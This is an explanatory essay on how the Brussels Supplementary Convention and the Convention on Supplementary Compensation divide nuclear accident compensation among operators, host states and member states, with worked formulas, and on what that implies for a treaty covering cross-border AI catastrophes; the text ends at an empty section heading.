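# Sharing the cost of an AI catastrophe between states: the nuclear liability conventions as a model

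## Why nuclear treaties added public money, and the question this raises for AI

International nuclear liability treaties set out who compensates the victims of an accident at a nuclear installation, at home or abroad. Unusually, two of them, the Brussels Supplementary Convention of 1963 and the Convention on Supplementary Compensation of 1997, require other member states to contribute public funds. If the damage exceeds what the company running the installation and its home state must cover, the other members pay part of the rest. Some researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to look at nuclear law as a model, because the failure or misuse of an advanced AI system could also cause losses in many countries that no single company could pay. No treaty divides losses from AI between states.

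### The bargain with the operator

Reactor accidents raise two difficulties for ordinary compensation law. Radioactive material drifts across borders, so victims may live under different courts and laws from the company that ran the plant. The damages can also exceed what the company can pay. The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* reports that evacuees from the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident had received over 11 trillion yen (tens of billions of US dollars) by late 2025. The association, which represents the industry, blames much of that sum on the Japanese government's evacuation policy rather than on radiation, but the operator was still liable for it.

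Since the 1950s governments have dealt with these difficulties through a bargain with the operator, the company or body legally responsible for the installation. The operator accepts strict liability, which means a victim must show that the accident caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Every claim goes to the operator, even if a supplier's defective part started the accident. This rule, called channeling, saves victims from having to work out which of dozens of contractors to sue, and it protects suppliers from lawsuits. The operator must also carry insurance or other financial security so that there is money to pay claims. A factsheet from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists other common principles, including equal treatment of victims, a time limit on claims, and a rule that the courts of a single country hear all the cases.

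In exchange, the law may cap what the operator owes. The first of the liability treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960, set a very low cap of at most 15 million Special Drawing Rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or about 21 million US dollars at April 2026 rates. The World Nuclear Association defends caps by arguing that nuclear power could not have kept contributing to energy supply if each operator had faced the whole risk alone. It also argues that a state that chooses nuclear power should act as insurer of last resort, as it does for other industries, and it objects to calling this a "subsidy". The first of these arguments has some historical support. Ha-Chi Tran (2026) recounts in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that private companies in the United States were reluctant to build reactors until the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 put federal guarantees behind their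 private insurance.

When an operator's liability is capped, victims bear any damage above the cap unless someone else pays. Public money was meant to cover that shortfall. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Brussels Convention Supplementary to the Paris Convention on Third Party Liability*, states created the 1963 treaty because they wanted additional funds for accidents in which the money available under the Paris Convention proved insufficient. They agreed that the extra money would come from the host state, where the liable operator's installation stands, and from all the other parties jointly.

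### How the four treaties fit together

Two treaties set the basic liability rules, and two others add public money. The Paris Convention covers most of Western Europe. The Vienna Convention of 1963, an IAEA treaty, has members mainly elsewhere, including Argentina, Brazil, Poland and Ukraine. For decades the two systems were separate, so victims in a Vienna state had no claim under the Paris rules after an accident in a Paris state. A Joint Protocol linked the systems in 1988, after the Chernobyl accident. The Brussels Supplementary Convention is open only to Paris members and lasts only as long as the Paris Convention. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation is independent of the other treaties and open to any state whose national law follows the basic principles in its annex, even if that state belongs to neither Paris nor Vienna. Twelve states had ratified it by April 2026, including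 the United States. China, the other leading AI power, belongs to none of the four treaties.

Both supplementary treaties reserve the jointly funded money for damage suffered in member states. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency, this is because the money is public and so goes to victims in states that agreed to take part. The arrangement resembles mutual insurance among governments. Each state accepts that it may have to pay for an accident elsewhere, and in return its own residents gain a claim on the other members.

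### How a loss passes through the tiers

Compensation comes in tiers, each used only when the one before it is exhausted. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that the operator must cover the first 200 million euros of any loss. The host state covers the next 300 million from its own budget, and all member states together cover another 200 million, which is the shared tier. These tiers would split the losses from three accidents of different sizes as follows.

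| Total loss (million euros) | Operator | Host state | Shared tier | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 650 | 200 | 300 | 150 | 0 |
| 900 | 200 | 300 | 200 | 200 |

In general, a tier that covers losses from *a* to *b* pays nothing if the total loss *L* is below *a*, *L* − *a* if *L* is between *a* and *b*, and *b* − *a* if *L* is above *b*. As the last row shows, a shared tier raises the limit on compensation but does not remove it.

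For a member state's treasury, the shared tier is a contingent liability, a payment that falls due only if a specified event happens. A state whose share of the tier is 10 percent under the treaty's contribution formula pays nothing after the small accident, 15 million euros after the middle one, and 20 million, the most it can owe for any one accident, after the largest. If the chance of an accident that exhausts the tier were one in a thousand each year, the state's expected annual cost from such accidents would be 20,000 euros. That is a trivial sum for a government, but the state may pay nothing for years and then have to find 20 million euros at once.

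The alternative is to collect the money beforehand. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021) describes this choice for guarantee funds in general. Advance contributions make it more credible that the money will be available in a crisis, but contributors may pay in more than is needed. Collecting contributions after the event avoids idle savings, but adds to the contributors' burdens at the worst moment. Under both nuclear conventions, states contribute after the accident.

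Governments carry something like this liability even where no treaty exists. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance-industry research body, puts losses from natural catastrophes in 2024 at 327 billion US dollars, 57 percent of them uninsured. It argues that such gaps push governments into slow, unpredictable relief that destabilizes their budgets. A treaty tier replaces part of this ad hoc relief with a stated maximum and an agreed division of the cost between states. This matters most to victims abroad, since a government under pressure to help after a disaster will usually help its own voters first.

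### What a cross-border AI catastrophe would be

Tran defines cross-border AI harms broadly, as those whose effects, scale or causes extend beyond one state. The definition covers cases as small as that of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because its chatbot had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. Tran writes that catastrophic harms exceed any single state's capacity to regulate and remedy them, and that they may occur suddenly or build up over years through cultural, informational or environmental damage.

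A compensation treaty modeled on the nuclear conventions needs a narrower definition. Here, a cross-border AI catastrophe means an identifiable event in which an AI system's behavior or misuse is a substantial cause of damage in two or more states, and the damage exceeds what the liable company and its insurers can pay. This excludes slow cultural change, because it has no date that could trigger a tier of compensation and no losses that a claims office could add up. It also excludes human extinction, which some AI researchers take seriously as a risk, because a fund needs survivors to compensate and governments able to pay them.

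The easiest case to picture is a cyber incident that disables services in many countries, for instance because an AI agent spreads malicious code or corrupts widely used software. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused this kind of disruption in July 2024, although no AI was involved. It did an estimated 10 billion dollars of damage worldwide and hit hospitals and banks (Afroze 2026, *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*). Damage to shared computing infrastructure can also spread across borders. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher 2026) describes how strikes on data centers in the Gulf in June 2026 interrupted banking, payments and transport in neighboring states that had no part in the conflict. Those strikes were acts of war, for which the basic nuclear conventions excuse the operator, but damage would spread from one country's servers to another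 country's banks in the same way after an accident.

In a second form, someone uses an AI system to design or release a dangerous pathogen. The sums involved are much larger. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States alone 16 trillion dollars. According to the same post, an AI system might help to deploy a more destructive virus. A third possibility, on Tran's list, is an error in automated trading or power grid control that spreads through connected systems before people can intervene.

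According to the Oxford Law Blogs post, even if no statute caps an AI company's liability, the company cannot pay more than it has, and the victims bear the rest of the loss. Lawyers call a firm that cannot pay the full damages judgment-proof. The question of who pays after the operator, which arose for nuclear accidents, therefore arises for AI whether or not legislators ever cap AI companies' liability.

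### What people have proposed for AI so far

Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, argues that the present patchwork of national laws and voluntary frameworks makes it harder for governments and companies to act on shared rules of responsibility when AI causes harm across borders. Proposals for AI treaties have mostly aimed at preventing the harm. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a pact under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research. Stauffacher recommends a binding instrument on loss of control and on biological, cyber and military misuse, along with promises that poorer countries will get access to the technology, but the recommendations do not cover compensation.

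The closest proposal to an international fund for AI appears to come from Erdélyi and Erdélyi. They propose guarantee schemes, modelled on the funds that protect bank depositors, to compensate people when ordinary liability fails because nobody could have foreseen the harm. They would begin with domestic funds for particular sectors, and they consider a "transnationally organized" system a remote prospect that should remain an option. Their proposal differs from the nuclear conventions in two ways. The AI industry would supply the money, normally without any public contribution, and they thought a crisis large enough to drain the funds was highly unlikely. They made this assessment in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and acknowledged that it might change.

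Tran's 2026 paper comes closer to the nuclear treaties. It compares vaccine injury programs, financial rescues and nuclear liability, and offers the layered nuclear system as one model to consider. In that system, private insurers pay first and national funds next, with cooperation between states as the final guarantor. Tran deliberately proposes no institution, citing the political and economic obstacles to a binding agreement, and has reservations about putting public money behind a private industry. The draft *Liability for Harms Across the AI Lifecycle* (2024), from the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence, a working group of the UN-convened Internet Governance Forum, also cites the Vienna Convention as a precedent. It calls for globally coordinated principles of AI liability but does not advocate a particular legislative model.

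Other writers have applied parts of the nuclear liability system within one country or one industry. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) would give frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, limited, strict and exclusive liability for catastrophic events, together with compulsory insurance. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, has published a model bill on strict liability, arguing that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories. Two other proposals would use public money. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, an earlier paper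 by Tran (2025), proposes state-backed, no-fault compensation for harm from AI systems that companies test under regulatory supervision. Among private arrangements, Afroze proposes mutual risk pools for AI companies and their customers, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues for catastrophe bonds, which pass extreme losses to investors. None of these proposals would have states pay for one another's AI losses under an agreed formula, so any such design has to extrapolate from nuclear law.

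### Who pays after the operator?

Suppose an AI system built in one country has caused 20 billion dollars of damage in thirty countries, and the responsible company has paid all it can.

One answer is that all states should share the remainder. The Brussels Supplementary Convention is based on this idea, and the Nuclear Energy Agency describes it as resting on "a strong bond of financial solidarity". Any member might be the next victim, and dividing the cost among many states keeps each state's share small. States with no frontier developer on their territory object that they would be paying for a risk they don't control and profit little from.

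That objection is a reason to charge states in proportion to the risk they host. Under the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, states with nuclear power plants supply more than 90 percent of the shared money. An AI version would need a measure to replace reactor capacity. Compute, the processing capacity of the chips that train and run AI models, is an obvious candidate, though a data center's chips may serve a company and customers on other continents.

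Others would have AI firms in different countries share the cost without public money, as shipowners do through the mutual insurance clubs on which Afroze models the AI pools. The firms that earn money from the technology would then pay for its accidents, up to the amount they could jointly raise.

Alternatively, the host state could pay alone, because it had the power to regulate the company and collected taxes from it. Victims in the other twenty-nine countries would then depend on whether one foreign government could afford to compensate them, and whether its parliament was willing to spend money on people who cannot vote for it.

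## All parties contribute: the Brussels Supplementary Convention

The Brussels Supplementary Convention, in force since 1974, has thirteen members, all of them European. The Nuclear Energy Agency lists four of them (Denmark, Germany, Italy and Norway) as having no operating nuclear power plant. If an accident at a French or Swedish reactor caused enough damage, all four would still have to contribute to the compensation.

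Members that generate no nuclear power contribute out of solidarity with those that do, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Brussels Supplementary Convention* (2020), an official commentary that the members adopted in 2010.

The commentary does not explain why parties without reactors should contribute. The most likely reason is that they have neighbors with reactors and want cover in case one fails. How good a bargain this is depends on how much they contribute and how much cover they get.

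### Three tiers up to €1.5 billion

The current amounts come from a protocol that the members signed in 2004 and that took effect in 2022. Under Article 3 of the consolidated text, in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Brussels Convention Supplementary to the Paris Convention* (2022), the victims of one accident can receive up to €1.5 billion in total.

The first tier of compensation comes from the operator. National law must make the operator of an ordinary nuclear plant liable for at least €700 million. If the operator's insurance is missing or falls short, the host state must make up the difference.

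The host state then uses public funds to cover the remaining damage, up to a total of €1.2 billion. If the operator's liability is set at the €700 million minimum, the host state pays up to €500 million. The Paris Convention lets a state set a limit as low as €70 million for a low-risk installation, but the €1.2 billion threshold stays the same, so the state may then have to pay up to €1.13 billion.

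All members, including the host state, pay into the shared tier, which is the last €300 million, between €1.2 billion and €1.5 billion. Court-awarded interest and costs come on top of these amounts, and whoever funds a tier also pays the interest and costs that belong to it. Members must let victims pursue their compensation in one set of proceedings, whatever the source of the money.

Marc Léger, who negotiated for France, recalls in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Bulletin de droit nucléaire n° 107* (2026) that much of the debate was about the amounts and who would be responsible for each tier. He writes that the €700 million figure matched what insurers' representatives had indicated their market could cover, though it may look arbitrary. Soon after the signing, the insurers disputed the figure. They regarded environmental damage as uninsurable and objected that a 30-year period for injury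 claims made it impossible to plan their reserves, but they have since changed their minds.

Léger regrets that the negotiators included no mechanism for updating the sums. This matters because the treaty was so slow to take effect. At 2 percent annual inflation, €1.5 billion would have lost about 30 percent of its purchasing power between 2004 and 2022, before any victim could have claimed it.

### When national law asks more of the operator

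Some members demand more than the minimum. Germany, for example, sets no limit on its operators' liability, although its law still has to fix an amount that they must insure. Any insurance above €700 million reduces what the host state must provide. If an operator has €1 billion of cover, its host state must provide €200 million plus its part of the shared tier, and if the cover is €1.2 billion or more, the state provides only its part of the shared tier.

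Under the 1982 version of the treaty, which the OECD's *Convention of 31 January 1963 Supplementary to the Paris Convention* (2018) reproduces, no government owed public money until the operator's funds ran out. This rule worked against states that required their operators to carry insurance that extended into the shared tier, which then covered damage between 175 and 300 million SDR. If a state required 300 million SDR of insurance, the other members could argue that the insurance already covered that range and that they owed nothing.

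In 1992 the Council of the OECD, the Nuclear Energy Agency's parent organization, recommended that, as a temporary fix, each member declare that it would still contribute to the shared 125 million, on top of whatever the operator's insurance had paid.

The 2004 protocol changed when the shared tier opens. Under the present Article 9(c), it opens at the same point for every state, once compensation reaches €1.2 billion, even if the operator still has money. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's commentary, the members wanted to avoid "penalising" states that impose higher limits.

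This rule can cost governments money that the operator's insurers would otherwise have paid. Suppose a state sets no limit on liability and requires €2 billion of insurance, and an accident does €1.8 billion of damage. The operator pays the first €1.2 billion, the thirteen governments pay the next €300 million, and the operator pays the remaining €300 million. If the members had carried over the 1992 solution, the operator's insurers would have paid the full €1.8 billion and the governments nothing. If the damage came to €2.3 billion, the operator would pay €2 billion and the governments €300 million under either rule.

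So for losses in the middle range, taxpayers in other countries pay what an insurer could have paid. The 2004 rule does treat host states alike, and it removes a reason for keeping insurance requirements low. But the 1992 solution already gave states with stricter requirements access to the shared money, after the operator's money had been used.

### The contribution formula

Article 12 fixes each member's part of the shared tier. If *g* is a state's share of the members' combined gross domestic product (GDP) and *p* is its share of the thermal power of all their reactors, its contribution in millions of euros is

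300 × (0.35 × *g* + 0.65 × *p*).

The members therefore raise €105 million according to GDP and €195 million according to thermal power. A state with 10 percent of the members' total GDP and no reactors owes 10 percent of the €105 million, or €10.5 million. A state with 20 percent of the GDP and half the thermal power owes 20 percent of the €105 million plus half of the €195 million, or €118.5 million.

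These are maximum amounts for one accident, and they exclude what a state pays as host. If the accident happened in the second of these states, and its operator's liability were capped at €700 million, that state would pay €500 million alone and then €118.5 million toward the shared tier. The other members together would pay €181.5 million, about 12 percent of the €1.5 billion. The state without reactors would pay its €10.5 million, and its residents could claim, alongside other victims, from €800 million of public money.

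The treaty also settles which figures to use, so states should have little to argue about after an accident except the damage. GDP comes from official OECD statistics for the year before the accident, at current prices. Thermal power comes from lists of installations that members file with the Belgian government, and for a licensed reactor it is the output that the national authorities have authorized. A reactor counts from the day it first reaches criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) until its operator has permanently removed all fuel from the core and stored it safely. Members have three months to object to an entry in another state's list.

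Thermal power has the advantage that anyone can look it up, but it is a rough measure of danger. A megawatt in an old reactor with a poor safety record counts the same as a megawatt in a new one. Only reactors count, although the treaty also covers accidents at other installations, such as fuel factories and storage sites. In their commentary, the members describe thermal power as an appropriate factor for measuring the risk from all the installations in a country, but they offer no evidence.

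### What Germany's reactor closures do to the shares

Germany closed its last three power reactors in April 2023. Once their fuel is out of the cores and safely stored, the thermal-power part of Germany's contribution falls to almost nothing (research reactors count, but they are small). The shared tier stays at €300 million, so the other members have to make up the difference.

When a state with a share *p* of the thermal power closes all its reactors, it saves €195 million × *p*. The remaining reactor states cover this sum in proportion to their own thermal power, and states without reactors pay nothing extra. A reactor state whose share of the thermal power was *q* now has a share of *q* / (1 − *p*).

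Suppose for simplicity that Germany has 25 percent of the members' GDP and had 10 percent of their thermal power before the closures.

| Member (invented shares) | Before (€ million) | After (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany: 25% of GDP, 10% of thermal power before closure | 45.75 | 26.25 |
| A member with 20% of GDP and half the thermal power | 118.5 | 129.3 |
| A member with 10% of GDP and no reactors | 10.5 | 10.5 |

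It makes sense to lower a country's share once it has shut its reactors, since it can no longer have a meltdown, but the details are harder to defend. The members together owe the same total even though they now host less risk, so the charge for each remaining megawatt is higher. The state in the second row pays almost €11 million more without having built anything. Germany also still has the spent fuel from its closed reactors. If an accident at a German storage site did enough damage, every member would have to contribute, with the reactor states paying most, and Germany's stored fuel would add nothing to its own share.

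Supporters of the "polluter pays" principle would raise the opposite objection. Under the formula, a small country with 1 percent of the GDP and 1 percent of the thermal power owes €3 million. In this example Germany, which has no power reactors, owes nearly nine times as much because it is large and rich. The formula divides the cost but has a negligible effect on energy policy, since no government would close a reactor to save €19.5 million on a payment it will probably never have to make.

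### New members add money

Under most formulas for dividing a fixed sum, each new member reduces what the others pay but adds nothing to the victims' compensation. The commentary calls a tier of this kind "closed". In 2004 the members made theirs partly open by adding Article 12bis, which increases the total when a new state accedes.

A new member increases the shared tier by 300 × (0.35 × *G′*/*G* + 0.65 × *P′*/*P*) million euros, where *G′* and *P′* are the newcomer's GDP and thermal power, and *G* and *P* are the existing members' totals. A state with no reactors and a GDP one-tenth of the existing members' total would raise the tier by €10.5 million, to €310.5 million. A state with the same GDP and one-tenth of the existing members' thermal power would raise it by €30 million.

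According to the commentary, the newcomer's money is added to the €300 million that the others go on paying. But if the members divide the enlarged tier by the ordinary formula, as Article 3 seems to require, the old members' contributions stay exactly the same only if the newcomer's GDP and thermal power are the same fraction of the existing totals. After the newcomer without reactors had joined, the state that owed €118.5 million would owe about €120.7 million, because 65 percent of the extra €10.5 million would fall on reactor states. These discrepancies are small, and the article achieves its main purpose.

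Nobody has yet used the Brussels Supplementary Convention. Its thirteen current members are the same thirteen that concluded the 2004 protocol. Other states can join only if all existing parties agree, at least under the original treaty (Nuclear Energy Agency, *Convention Supplementary to the Paris Convention of 29 July 1960*, 2023).

### How the shared part shrank

The present balance between operator, host state and group is recent. The three versions of the treaty compare as follows.

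| | 1963 text | 1982 text | 2004 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1974 | 1991 | 2022 |
| Currency | units of account | SDR | euros |
| Operator's minimum (million) | 5 | 5 | 700 |
| Host state pays up to (million) | 70 | 175 | 1,200 |
| All members pay up to (million) | 120 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Shared tier as part of the total | 42% | 42% | 20% |
| Weight of national income | 50% | 50% | 35% |
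| Weight of thermal power | 50% | 50% | 65% |

In 1982 the members multiplied both public thresholds by two and a half and changed little else. The *Protocol To Amend The Convention Of 31 January 1963* kept the formula and left the operator's minimum at 5 million, so governments could still pay more than 98 percent of the largest loss the treaty covered. The formula used gross national product then, and the members have since switched to GDP because it is the usual choice in international statistics.

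The Chernobyl accident of 1986 showed members that the sums available under the liability treaties were far too small for the damage a reactor could do, according to Léger in the Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin. When governments raised the amounts, they placed most of the increase on operators, whose minimum contribution rose from under 2 percent of the total to 47 percent. The shared tier roughly doubled in money, but its part of the total fell by half because everything below it grew faster.

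States without reactors gained from both the smaller share of the total that members fund jointly and the new weights in the contribution formula. Under the 1982 text, a state with 10 percent of the members' income and no reactors would have owed 6.25 million SDR, or 2.1 percent of the full 300 million. Today it would owe €10.5 million, or 0.7 percent of €1.5 billion.

### Who can draw on the public money

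The two public tiers cover only damage in members' territory, with some exceptions at sea. The exceptions cover members' nationals, ships and aircraft beyond territorial waters, and damage connected with natural resources in a member's exclusive economic zone. The first €700 million, which comes from the operator, follows the wider rules of the Paris Convention, so victims in some non-member countries can claim from it but not from the public tiers.

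The Paris Convention allows a host state to extend compensation to victims in additional countries through its own legislation. More claimants would use up the operator's money sooner, so the other governments would have to pay earlier. Under Article 14(b) of the Brussels Convention, therefore, a member does not have to contribute because of such an extension unless it has consented to it.

The courts of a member state must also have jurisdiction over the claims, so that outside courts cannot issue judgments that the members' taxpayers would have to pay. The rule can also hurt the members' own residents. If an accident happened in a Paris Convention country that had not joined the Brussels treaty, perhaps while nuclear material was in transit, that country's courts would hear the case, and victims in a neighboring Brussels state would get nothing from the public tiers. The Nuclear Energy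 Agency's commentary describes such a case as highly unlikely.

Article 15 allows a member to be more generous at its own expense, by agreeing with a non-member state to compensate victims in that state from public funds. According to the commentary, no state has ever done so.

The sharing arrangement also excludes military installations. In an annex, the members declare that at least €1.5 billion must be available to compensate victims of an accident at such an installation, without discrimination among the members' nationals, but the host state must provide all of the money.

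If the damage exceeds €1.5 billion, a member government may ration the money, for instance by setting priorities or paying each victim the same fraction of the loss, but it may not favor its own citizens over those of other members. The safeguard is weaker when operator money remains above €1.5 billion, because the conference that adopted the 2004 protocols only recommended that members not impose special conditions on victims in states with no nuclear installations, or in nuclear states that offer equivalent benefits in return.

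### A compromise between two principles

In their commentary, the members link the formula's heavy weighting of thermal power to the "polluter pays" principle. They concede that the formula is "the result of a compromise", in which non-nuclear states' payments represent solidarity.

The concession is fair, but the "polluter pays" label fits the other half of the arrangement only loosely. If a Finnish reactor failed, Spain would pay according to the size of its own reactors, which had nothing to do with the accident. This is closer to an insurance premium, with everyone who brings risk into the pool helping to cover the losses when any member has an accident. The polluter in the ordinary sense pays in the operator's tier, and to some extent through its host state.

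The members have moved away from the principle on one point. The 1963 and 1982 texts let a state legislate to recover public money from an operator whose fault had caused the damage, but the current Article 5 does not. Contributing governments now have only the rights of recovery that the operator would have, either against a person who meant to cause the damage or under a contract that expressly provides for recovery. The treaty therefore does not require a careless operator that has met its own liability to reimburse them.

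The weights do not follow from either principle. The commentary gives no calculation for the 65 percent, and the earlier texts used 50 percent with the same two measures. The solidarity element is now small. The part of the shared tier that members pay according to GDP comes to €105 million, or 7 percent of the whole €1.5 billion, compared with 21 percent under the 1982 text, and states with reactors pay some of that share.

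Opponents of nuclear power may still resent the payment, however small, because the commentary refers to solidarity with states that generate nuclear power, not with victims. Nuclear liability law in general has long faced a similar suspicion. In *The reform of the Paris Convention on Third Party Liability*, Dussart Desart (2005) acknowledged the accusation that some of the law's founding principles were also meant to protect an infant industry, but maintained that they had stood the test of time.

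The better defense of basing contributions partly on GDP is that non-nuclear states are buying protection. A larger economy has more property and income to lose, so GDP is a crude measure of what that protection is worth. This argument is weaker for a country far from any reactor. It might be stronger for AI, since malicious code can reach a distant country as easily as a neighboring one, and few governments could be sure that their residents would never need compensation.

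## States with reactors pay most: the Convention on Supplementary Compensation

After Chernobyl, governments at the IAEA tried to extend Western Europe's system of shared public compensation to the rest of the world. Distance became a practical problem because some countries are far from any reactor. New Zealand, for example, has no reactors, and the nearest nuclear power plant is thousands of kilometers away.

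The Convention on Supplementary Compensation, adopted in 1997 and in force since 2015, relies mainly on a different principle, that states should pay in proportion to the risk they host. A state with reactors chose to license them, decides how strictly to inspect them, and uses their electricity. It should therefore provide most of the money for accidents, since a state that has decided against nuclear power has not added to the risk. The principle also suits a worldwide treaty because most countries have no nuclear power, and few of them will join if joining is expensive.

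### The national tier

Article III of the IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* requires the host state to ensure that at least 300 million special drawing rights (SDR) are available to victims. That was about 370 million euros in May 2020, according to the IAEA's official commentary, *The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, which also covers this convention.

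The host state can choose how to fund the national tier of 300 million SDR. It may make the operator liable for the full amount. If it belongs to neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention, it may instead limit the operator's liability to 150 million SDR, or to as little as 5 million for a low-risk installation, and pay the difference. It must also cover any shortfall in the operator's insurance. A state can declare a national tier larger than 300 million, in which case the other members pay only when damage exceeds that larger amount.

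When the national tier runs out, all members contribute to the shared tier, which the IAEA calls an international fund. The host state's law may allow governments to recover their contributions from an operator whose fault caused the damage. The Brussels members gave up this option in 2004.

### A price per megawatt

The Brussels Supplementary Convention divides a fixed sum of 300 million euros among its member states. Article IV of the 1997 convention instead sets a charge for each megawatt of reactor capacity, so the size of the shared tier depends on which states have joined.

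Each state first owes 300 SDR for every megawatt of its reactors' thermal power. The members add up these amounts, take 10 percent of the sum, and divide that extra 10 percent among themselves by UN rate of assessment, the percentage of the regular United Nations budget that a state must pay. If *m* is a state's thermal power in megawatts, *M* is the total for all members, *r* is the state's UN rate and *R* is the sum of the members' UN rates, its contribution in SDR is

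300 × *m* + 30 × *M* × (*r* / *R*).

The members together owe 330 SDR per megawatt. About 91 percent of this depends on reactors, compared with 65 percent under the Brussels formula. States with reactors also pay part of the rest, so the IAEA puts their combined share at over 95 percent.

Suppose that the convention had only three members, with these invented figures.

| State | Thermal power (MW) | UN rate | Owed for reactors (million SDR) | Owed by UN rate (million SDR) | Total (million SDR) |
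|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 350,000 | 20% | 105.0 | 8.0 | 113.0 |
| B | 50,000 | 8% | 15.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| C | 0 | 2% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All | 400,000 | 30% | 120.0 | 12.0 | 132.0 |

If B closed its reactors, the total would fall by 16.5 million SDR, and A would pay slightly less than before. Under the Brussels formula, A would make up part of what B no longer paid. The 1997 formula is fairer to the remaining reactor states, but each closure shrinks the shared tier and leaves less money for victims.

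Only a new member with reactors increases the total, because the second part is always 10 percent of the first, however many states divide it. A new member without reactors adds potential claimants, and its payment only reduces what the other members owe.

As under the Brussels treaty, the formula counts only reactors. During the negotiations, some delegations wanted to include reprocessing plants, which extract reusable material from spent fuel, but too few others supported the idea. Research reactors count, which matters for the 2026 amendment.

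### The ceiling on large contributors

In the example, A owes 86 percent of the money. The negotiators expected the United States to owe a similarly large share in the treaty's early years. They considered American participation essential because the shared tier would have been too small without it. To help secure it, they included a clause in the treaty's annex that lets a state keep its existing liability law if that law met certain conditions on 1 January 1995, which in practice only American law did.

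Article IV.1(c) also limits each state's payment to its UN rate plus 8 percentage points, taken as a share of the total. In the example, A's ceiling is 28 percent of 132 million SDR, or about 37 million. B's ceiling is 16 percent, or about 21 million, which is more than B owes, so the ceiling doesn't reduce B's payment.

The ceiling does not apply to the host state. Belgium, Ireland, Lithuania, Luxembourg and Portugal proposed this exception at the conference that adopted the treaty. Oddly, it makes the amount available to victims depend on where the accident happens.

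| Accident in | A pays (million SDR) | B pays (million SDR) | C pays (million SDR) | Shared tier (million SDR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 113.0 | 18.2 | 0.8 | 132.0 |
| State B | 37.0 | 18.2 | 0.8 | 56.0 |

The other members do not make up the missing 76 million SDR, because Article IV reduces the largest contributor's bill without raising anyone else's. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on Supplemental Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, an article-by-article analysis, confirms that the fund is "somewhat smaller" when the ceiling applies. According to the analysis, negotiators accepted the smaller fund because major nuclear countries would probably not have ratified a treaty that exposed them to a disproportionate bill in its early years. The United States' UN rate was then 25 percent, so its ceiling was 33 percent.

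Even with its 28 percent cap, A would pay 37 of the 56 million SDR actually collected after an accident in B, or two-thirds, because the cap is calculated from the total before the reduction. The convention can also be read as capping A's share at 28 percent of what the members actually collect. A would then owe only 7.4 million SDR, and the shared tier would drop to 26.4 million. The first reading fits the State Department's phrase "somewhat smaller" better, and it avoids calculating a contribution from a total that depends on that contribution.

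The negotiators meant the ceiling to be temporary. Once the members' combined thermal power reaches 625,000 megawatts, the allowance on top of the UN rate rises from 8 percentage points to 9, and it rises another point for each further 75,000 megawatts. At one million megawatts it would be 14 points. The ceiling would also be less necessary if more states joined, since no single state would account for so much of the total.

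### Why the UK expected a fund of only £120 million

The UK joined the convention on 1 January 2026. In its 2025 *Explanatory Memorandum on the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero estimated that the shared tier would come to about £120 million per accident, of which the UK would pay about £6.6 million. The Treasury approved this as a contingent liability.

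The £120 million is less than the formula should produce. The convention could take effect only when at least five states with a combined 400,000 megawatts of thermal power had joined, and at 330 SDR per megawatt their contributions would total 132 million SDR. One SDR is worth slightly more than a pound, so that is more than £132 million. Yet the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) lists a shared tier of 117.9 million SDR, which the agency obtained from the IAEA's online calculator in January 2026.

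Without a ceiling, the calculator's figure of 117.9 million SDR would imply that members have a combined capacity of only 357,000 megawatts. That is hard to believe, because the treaty could not take effect until its members had 400,000 megawatts, and more states have joined since. The calculator probably applies the ceiling without redistributing the excess to other members. If so, the ceiling reduces the compensation available to victims by at least 14 million SDR, and probably by more, since members' real capacity is likely to be above the minimum.

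The UK's own £6.6 million, however, comes from the ordinary formula and not the ceiling, since it is 5.5 percent of £120 million and no state's ceiling can be lower than 8 percent. The UK would pay more if the treaty divided the excess among the other members.

The published figure would also be too low for some accidents. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency gives the same 117.9 million SDR for countries as different as Japan and Benin, which suggests that it does not adjust for where the accident happens. The United States almost certainly gains most from the ceiling on contributions, but it would owe its full contribution if the accident happened there, so the shared tier would be larger.

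For most accidents, though, the treaty provides much less than its negotiators intended. The chairman of the negotiating committee first proposed a rate of 350 SDR per megawatt, so that the shared tier would reach at least 300 million SDR even with the ceiling and a realistic number of early members. The chairman reduced the rate to 300 SDR after several delegations found it too high. The shared tier is now about 39 percent of the 300 million SDR target. Together with the minimum national tier, it guarantees roughly 420 million SDR, or a little over 500 million euros at the May 2020 rate, which is about a third of what the Brussels treaty provides.

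The UK belongs to both the Brussels treaty and the 1997 convention. According to the IAEA commentary, a Brussels member that joins the 1997 convention may have to contribute to the shared money under each. The Brussels treaty lets its members use one payment to meet both obligations only if all of them have joined the 1997 convention, and most have not.

### Half the money is for victims abroad

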